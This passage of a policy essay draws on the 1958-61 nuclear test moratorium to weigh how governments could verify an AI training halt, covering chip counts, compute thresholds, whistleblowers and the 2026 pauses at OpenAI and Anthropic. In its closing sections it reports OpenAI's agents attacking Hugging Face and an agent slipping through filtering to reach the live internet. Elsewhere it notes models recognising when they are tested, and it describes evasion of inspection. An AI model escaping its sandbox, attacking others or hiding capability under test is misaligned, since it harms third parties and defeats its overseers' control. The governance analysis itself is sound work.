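Inspectors could start visiting data centres almost at once. They would count the chips, install cameras and return to check that no chips had been removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a finding that the most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

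Counting chips does not show what they are computing. The simplest remedy is to switch off any chips whose work nobody can verify and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting down the whole site as a reliable last resort, but this would also end the site's permitted services.

Governments could practise some of these methods before agreeing to a halt. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using them to check that exported American chips stay with their approved buyers. It describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established, and audits of how much computing cloud companies provide to customers as novel.

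### People who know

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help most in finding secret projects. A whistleblower programme could offer money, anonymity and asylum for the person's family. The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could look for chip rentals, unusual hiring or researchers who suddenly stop publishing.

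The treaty banning chemical weapons also offers a precedent for questioning and searching. Its inspectors can interview staff, and any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice. The country cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

These methods could be used now because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme reveals nothing if everyone involved is loyal, and a good liar can defeat an interview. Secret AI research would also be harder to spot than a secret weapons programme, because chips and data centres are the only conspicuous physical things it needs.

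Secret AI projects may become even harder to detect once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, because a project would then need mainly chips rather than human experts, any of whom might reveal the project. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verification, particularly if AI reaches this point before governments agree on a halt.

He lists 28 ways to verify or support limits on research. One that looks promising is to review the code for every training run on monitored chips, looking for new methods. A secret group might discover something on a small hidden cluster, but could not use it on a large monitored one without showing it to the inspectors. AI could do much of the reviewing, so fewer people would have to see a company's secrets, but inspectors would need a way to know that the AI was reliable.

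### Who pays for the research?

No government or foundation appears to publish total spending on AI verification research, so the amount is hard to judge. Much of the published work comes from think tanks and small non-profits. Baker and two of his four co-authors are at RAND, Scher is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Koopmanschap and Barten are at the Existential Risk Observatory.

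Baker and colleagues list funding among the field's open challenges. They suggest it could come from government AI safety institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, which once ran Project Vela, but they do not estimate how much is needed. They also want pilot programmes, and teams paid to try to defeat each method. Many of the technologies they describe do not yet exist or have never been tested against a serious attempt to cheat.

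### Why a compute threshold may lose its meaning

Governments considering a halt want to prevent more capable models, but computing operations are easier to measure than capabilities. A limit on those operations is useful only as long as more capable models need more of them.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A halt that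 banned only runs above 10^26 operations would therefore have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models.

Outsiders had generally assumed larger numbers. Four days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers. He put that threshold at about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss some quite capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

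Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that one of them took 3 × 10^26, and that methods developed in 2026 have since made training about three times as efficient. If so, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match that model.

But the amount of computation required keeps falling. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in a little over four. In the table above, a developer who wanted to finish in 289 days would need 10,000 H100-equivalents today, 1,000 after two years and 100 after four. Most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents can be found, but finding one with 100 is not feasible. Newer chips also need less space and power for the same work.

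Finke (2026) concludes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute would not by itself pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but they would then have to search for smaller and smaller sites. They could also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

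Restricting research could help a great deal even if some people cheated. Scher guesses that a ban backed by criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency that now takes two years would take about 21 years at the 10% level. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since the researchers most willing to break the law might have government support, and AI systems could replace many of those who stopped.

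### Could inspectors measure the model instead?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks progress in pretraining more directly than a count of operations, but Kaplan points out that reinforcement learning does not affect it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning.

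Inspectors could test capability directly, but only in models they have access to. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested, so a low score does not prove that a model is weak. Scher would treat an unexplained improvement as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI differs from nuclear arms control in a basic way because no comparable measurement would reveal a harmful AI system in advance. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Their objection is strong against rules about what a model can do, but weaker against limits on chips, which inspectors can count. However, chip limits become less useful as training becomes more efficient.

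The optimists mostly agree about these problems but think governments could work around them. Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even one needed very soon, with enough political will. Inspectors with generous access to data centres could often make up for technology that does not yet exist. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but do not think verification could enforce a fixed limit on computing or capability indefinitely. They think it could give governments time to understand new AI systems and prepare defences before those systems spread.

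## What do the moratorium years suggest for verification research during an AI halt?

The moratorium suggests that governments considering an AI halt should pay for verification research before it begins, and should collect the data inspectors will need while large training runs are still legal. It also suggests that better research alone will not produce an agreement. These lessons come from one case, and the differences between bombs and AI make some of them much weaker. The most important difference is that seismologists could study underground tests from thousands of kilometres away, while most checks on AI training require access to the building.

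### Starting early

Project Vela had its large budget for only the last fourteen months of the 34-month moratorium. If an AI halt lasted as long and its research programme started as slowly, the money would arrive in month 20. The quickest hardware check that Scher and Thiergart describe, an add-on processor, needs up to two years of design and testing, so it might not be ready until month 44, ten months after the halt had ended. If governments paid for the work two years before a halt, inspectors could start installing the processor on the first day.

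Baker and colleagues make a similar point without referring to this history. They think investment, pilot programmes and attempts to defeat each method will determine whether governments have "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies" when they need them.

But insisting on research first can easily become an excuse for doing nothing. From 1946 the Americans demanded working controls before any political agreement, and twelve years later they had neither the controls nor an agreement. Seismologists got their funding because diplomats were already negotiating, so a government that waits for the science may wait a long time. An AI halt could begin with cruder checks already usable today, such as counting chips and interviewing staff. Early research would make a halt safer, but the lack of it is a weak reason to refuse one.

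### Recording what a training run looks like

For most of the moratorium, American estimates of distant signals were based on three underground explosions, all in the same kind of Nevada rock. Vela's scientists wanted twelve more explosions but got none. Three months after testing resumed, the Gnome test showed that the American formula for estimating these signals failed in a different kind of rock.

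An AI halt could create the same shortage. Inspectors need records from clusters training large models, and from clusters doing permitted work, to tell the two apart by power use or network traffic. Companies generate this information all the time. Before a halt, governments could ask them to keep the power, network and software logs of several large training runs, made with different chips and methods, and to store them where inspectors from both sides could use them.

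AI researchers could test verification methods with less risk of advancing the restricted technology than the seismologists faced. A developer can repeat an old training run, get a model no better than one that already exists, and delete it afterwards. Vela's nuclear shots needed yields that existing bombs did not provide, so even a purely seismic experiment might have taught weapon designers something. Small training runs would also remain legal under most proposals.

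These substitutes have limits. Small runs may be a poor guide to large ones, just as Project Cowboy's chemical charges could not establish how well a cavity would muffle a nuclear explosion. A cheat might also use new methods that don't appear in old runs. A large "calibration" run could conceal forbidden work, which is roughly what the Soviets suspected of Vela. To rule that out, the other side would need to see the code, which would raise the same argument about secrets as the American offer to open their bombs.

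### How much cheating is too much?

In 1958 James Fisk tried to find out what risk his government would accept and got no answer. The Bethe panel had the same problem earlier that year. Richards and Zavales point out that the panel judged the political effects of a ban although none of its members was a diplomat or political scientist. They add that this confusion of technical and political questions "persists in test ban debates to this day".

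Governments planning an AI halt could set a detection standard, such as a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 10^25 operations before it finishes. Researchers could then work out what that requires. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 29 days for such a run, so a cheat could start and finish between monthly inspections. A site with 100,000 would need three days, and only continuous monitoring would meet the standard.

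A clear standard for inspectors does not guarantee a sensible rule. Baker and colleagues treat the rule's adequacy as a separate problem, because inspectors might prove that a developer stayed below a limit on operations and the resulting model could still be dangerous.

Governments would also have to decide what would end the halt. Finke examined agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found that none specified the conditions under which it would lapse entirely. They mostly cover what happens if a country wants to leave early. A condition tied to the danger itself, such as progress in making AI safe, is hard to verify. A fixed date avoids that problem, but developers who expect the limits to expire can spend the halt preparing to race ahead. Soviet weapons engineers evidently made such preparations before September 1961.

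A standard settled in advance may soon be wrong. Fedorov treated the 1958 experts' report as binding, and for ten months the Soviets refused even to discuss newer data. An AI standard would become outdated faster, because training keeps getting more efficient. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period and setting up a new organisation that will specify, when the period ends, the conditions for relaxing the limits. This seems better than setting a permanent number, but it postpones the hardest argument in the hope that governments will by then know more and trust each other at least as much as they do now.

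### Studying evasion together

The Soviets learned of decoupling as a finished American discovery by Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban. They took it as an attempt to wreck the talks. If scientists from both sides had looked for ways to cheat, neither side could so easily have blamed the other for finding one.

During an AI halt, teams from rival countries could try to defeat the same network tap or security chip and share what they learned. They should also estimate how hard each trick would be in practice. Latter's calculation alarmed officials years before anyone knew how difficult it was to prepare a suitable cavity.

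Rivals may be unable to cooperate this closely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Security features in AI chips are also complex. Methods of cheating may also spread more easily than they did in 1959. A country that learned about decoupling still had to dig an enormous hole, while one that learned how to falsify a chip's records might only have to copy a program.

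The Soviets refused to test decoupling even when invited to plan joint research in 1960. A more modest arrangement might have a better chance. Each side could test the equipment the other proposed, after both had agreed that finding a flaw would not count as bad faith.

### Who should do the research?

Eisenhower's advisers kept Vela away from the Atomic Energy Commission because the commission was hostile to a test ban. But the Defense Department planned to add studies of weapons effects to the programme, which still gave the Soviets a good reason to distrust it.

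The people who know most about training frontier AI work for the companies that a halt would restrict. Finke expects such companies to work hard to satisfy whatever condition would lift the limits, regardless of the condition's purpose. Someone who wanted the halt to continue might have the opposite bias and try to prolong it after AI development had become safe.

Vela's record suggests that the choice of agency may matter less than it seems. The Defense Department had little enthusiasm for a ban, yet in 1962 it released the Vela results that weakened the American case for inspections. The Soviets would probably have distrusted any American agency. It helped that Vela was fairly open, so outsiders could check much of its work. This openness would be harder to copy in AI verification, because the data include trade secrets that could also help a rival government. Where outsiders cannot check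 the evidence, it matters more that the people who can see it are independent.

### Waiting for good news

American scientists reported most of their bad news about monitoring in 1959 and most of their good news in 1962 and 1963. Governments should therefore expect the first serious tests of AI verification to reveal weaknesses. Baker and colleagues already say that a cheater could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. If politicians treat the first results as final, they may abandon methods that would have worked a few years later.

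Seismologists could learn to tell explosions from earthquakes because the two produce different waves. Nobody knows whether permitted and forbidden AI work differ in some way that a determined cheat cannot disguise. Earthquakes occur naturally, without anyone disguising them, but the owner of a data centre can change its software, rearrange its network and add misleading work.

Verifying an AI halt may also get harder over time. A 1 kt explosion stayed the same size while seismologists improved their instruments, but if training keeps getting more efficient, AI inspectors will have to look for ever smaller violations. The moratorium years give a reason to continue research after a bad first result, but they don't show that later results will be better.

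### Numbers science cannot supply

American estimates of the number of unidentified Soviet seismic events above magnitude 4.75 fell by about four-fifths between 1960 and 1962, but the American and Soviet governments still could not agree on a number of inspections. Governments negotiating an AI halt would have to agree on similar numbers, including the computing limit, the permitted error and the number of surprise visits. Research might show that accountants can track a company's computing to within 6%, but governments would still have to decide whether that is accurate enough.

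Inspections of known data centres might be less contentious than inspections of earthquakes. Soviet earthquakes happened in different places, so each visit would have meant letting foreigners into another part of the country. Declared data centres don't move, so governments could station inspectors at every large one and would not need to argue over a quota of visits.

Hidden sites would revive the argument over inspections, because inspectors would want to search places the host had not declared. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, even without proof of a forbidden training run. Luis Padilla Nervo similarly proposed in 1962 that a refusal to invite inspectors should free the other countries to leave the treaty. Governments would still have to agree on how often each could demand a search and how strong its suspicions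 must be.

### What bombs and training runs do not share

The 1963 treaty needed no inspectors because most of the tests it banned produced signals that crossed borders. Governments that failed to agree on verifying an AI halt would find it harder to fall back on a treaty without inspectors, because from outside a country they can watch large data centres being built but can see very little of what the chips inside are doing. The nearest equivalent to the 1963 treaty might be a limit on building very large data centres, which would allow existing ones to keep running.

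Spies might make up for some of this. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet agents penetrated despite its heavy security. A secret AI project might leak in the same way, but if AI did most of the work, there would be fewer people to recruit as spies.

AI inspectors would also have to recalibrate their methods for each new generation of chips and each new way of training, whereas the corrections that seismologists worked out for Nevada in the 1960s still apply because the rock has not changed. But engineers can redesign chips to make them easier to monitor. Hickey, another scholar whom Hatz reviews, concludes from the 1987 missile treaty that governments should act now to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier for inspectors to tell apart later.

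An AI halt would be more complicated than the test moratorium because private companies now do most of the frontier work. In 1958 three governments could stop nearly all the world's nuclear tests by giving orders to their own laboratories. In an AI halt, a government would have to check its own companies before it could reassure anyone else. However, companies can try out verification methods without waiting for a treaty.

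**AI that speeds up AI research** could leave verification researchers much less time than seismologists had. It took seismologists until the late 1960s, about ten years after the Conference of Experts, to monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Nobody can say how far AI might advance in ten years, even if large training runs are halted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was already accelerating research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

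According to Richards and Zavales, a panel under Hans Bethe studied the 1961 Soviet tests and concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. Similarly, an AI halt that limited only large training runs would leave researchers free to improve their methods on small ones, with help from AI systems. Those systems could also help inspectors. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company has used its strongest models to search for weaknesses in the environments where it trains new ones. It is unclear whether AI would help inspectors or cheats more.

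More participants in an AI halt would create further problems. Only three countries negotiated at Geneva, and a fourth, France, still disrupted the talks. Richards and Zavales report that in 1961 Semyon Tsarapkin called the French tests a serious obstacle and accused the Americans of prolonging the negotiations until France could take over NATO's weapons research.

Finke considers an AI agreement among China and the members of NATO, with some weaker AI powers outside it. If an outsider bought enough chips to catch up, members would want to be free to respond. Finke therefore suggests that a member should give four months' notice before leaving, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre. That is short for a treaty, but much longer than the notice the Soviet Union gave in 1961, when it resumed testing within two days of announcing that it would.

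### Is the nuclear analogy any use?

Scholars disagree about how much people can learn about AI from nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to discuss AI. Critics say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Verification is one of their main concerns, because software is intangible, changes quickly and is spread among many developers. They also point out that nothing has created a shared fear of AI comparable to the fear of atomic weapons after Hiroshima.

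Mauricio Baker gave the most direct reply in 2023, two years before he and his colleagues described their six layers. He studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification. He argued that inspectors could reduce the problems of verifying AI to a level that nuclear inspectors had already handled, if they concentrated on things they can check, above all chips, and if governments developed the methods in advance.

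Girish Sastry and others also compare chips to uranium, because both are physical inputs that a government can control. But they acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. A finished model can also be copied, and controlling the chips that trained it does not retrieve the copies. Baker's argument is therefore strongest for a halt on new large training runs and much weaker once a dangerous model exists.

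Hatz concludes that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps to learn that a nuclear method would fail for AI. This defence is reasonable as long as people look for the failures. The moratorium is a good place to look, since it shows how negotiators can spend years arguing about measurements that later turn out to be wrong. It is less helpful on how to count chips, for which nuclear materials accounting is probably a better model.

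Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failure of early plans for international control of the atom, warn about drawing conclusions from one case. Ord notes that nobody can see how history would have gone otherwise. We can't know, for example, whether funding Vela two years earlier would have changed how the moratorium ended, and the Soviets might have resumed testing anyway because of the Berlin crisis.

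A crisis might produce the political agreement that AI now lacks. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a severe threat can bring even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. That crisis helped bring about the partial test ban, but it didn't settle the dispute over verification. The talks on inspections collapsed about three months after the crisis.

### OpenAI stops twice

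Two short pauses at OpenAI in 2026 offer a small test of some of these ideas. The first came after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and after early signs that its unreleased Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI disclosed the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

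*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the new safeguards were not enough. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped that training run and then paused other work on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause ended on 1 October.

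| | Moratorium | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 34 months | two weeks | 11 days |
| What stopped | nuclear tests by three countries | reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Condition for restarting | none that all three accepted | better security and wider monitoring | gap closed, further attacks tested |
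| Who decided | each government for itself | OpenAI | OpenAI |

OpenAI's pauses fit the lesson about early results, since the first repairs failed and later testing by the company's own models found more weaknesses. The pauses also show that small experiments can continue while large ones are on hold. In August the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards, and it moved safety research into the new secure environments first.

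OpenAI could restart fairly quickly because it had stopped for a narrow reason. A team can test whether it has closed a gap in a filter, but showing that more capable AI would be safe is much harder. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* admits that it will be difficult to make such safety arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The pauses offer very little evidence about verification between governments. OpenAI chose to stop, judged its own repairs and decided when to continue, so no rival had to believe it. Its monitors, which use computing equal to about 20% of the inference they watch, look for misbehaviour by AI models and would not reveal whether the company was breaking a promise to another country. OpenAI says it will promote international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", but it has not had to submit to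 one.

### Anthropic's resident evaluators

Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. It said evaluators needed expertise in frontier models and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate. The Soviets and Americans never found people whom both sides would accept as expert and independent.

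The earlier arrangement had been much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing. In November, after METR had seen far more, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on the missing evidence.

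These results suggest that deeper access can make an inspector better informed without making the public much better informed. Readers who trust METR can accept its conclusions, but a rival government probably would not, just as Albert Latter did not accept the Soviet report on the Kirgizia explosion in 1960.

Good access did not end disagreement about thresholds either. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Rival governments will probably disagree about such thresholds more than a company and the evaluators it invited.

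METR also had an easier job than a treaty inspector, because Anthropic wanted it there and had promised stronger outside assessment. The arrangement is a useful trial of how to protect secrets while an outsider examines them, but it does not show that the United States would admit Chinese inspectors to Anthropic, or that China would admit American inspectors to its laboratories. It also does not test whether inspectors could find a project that their host was determined to hide.
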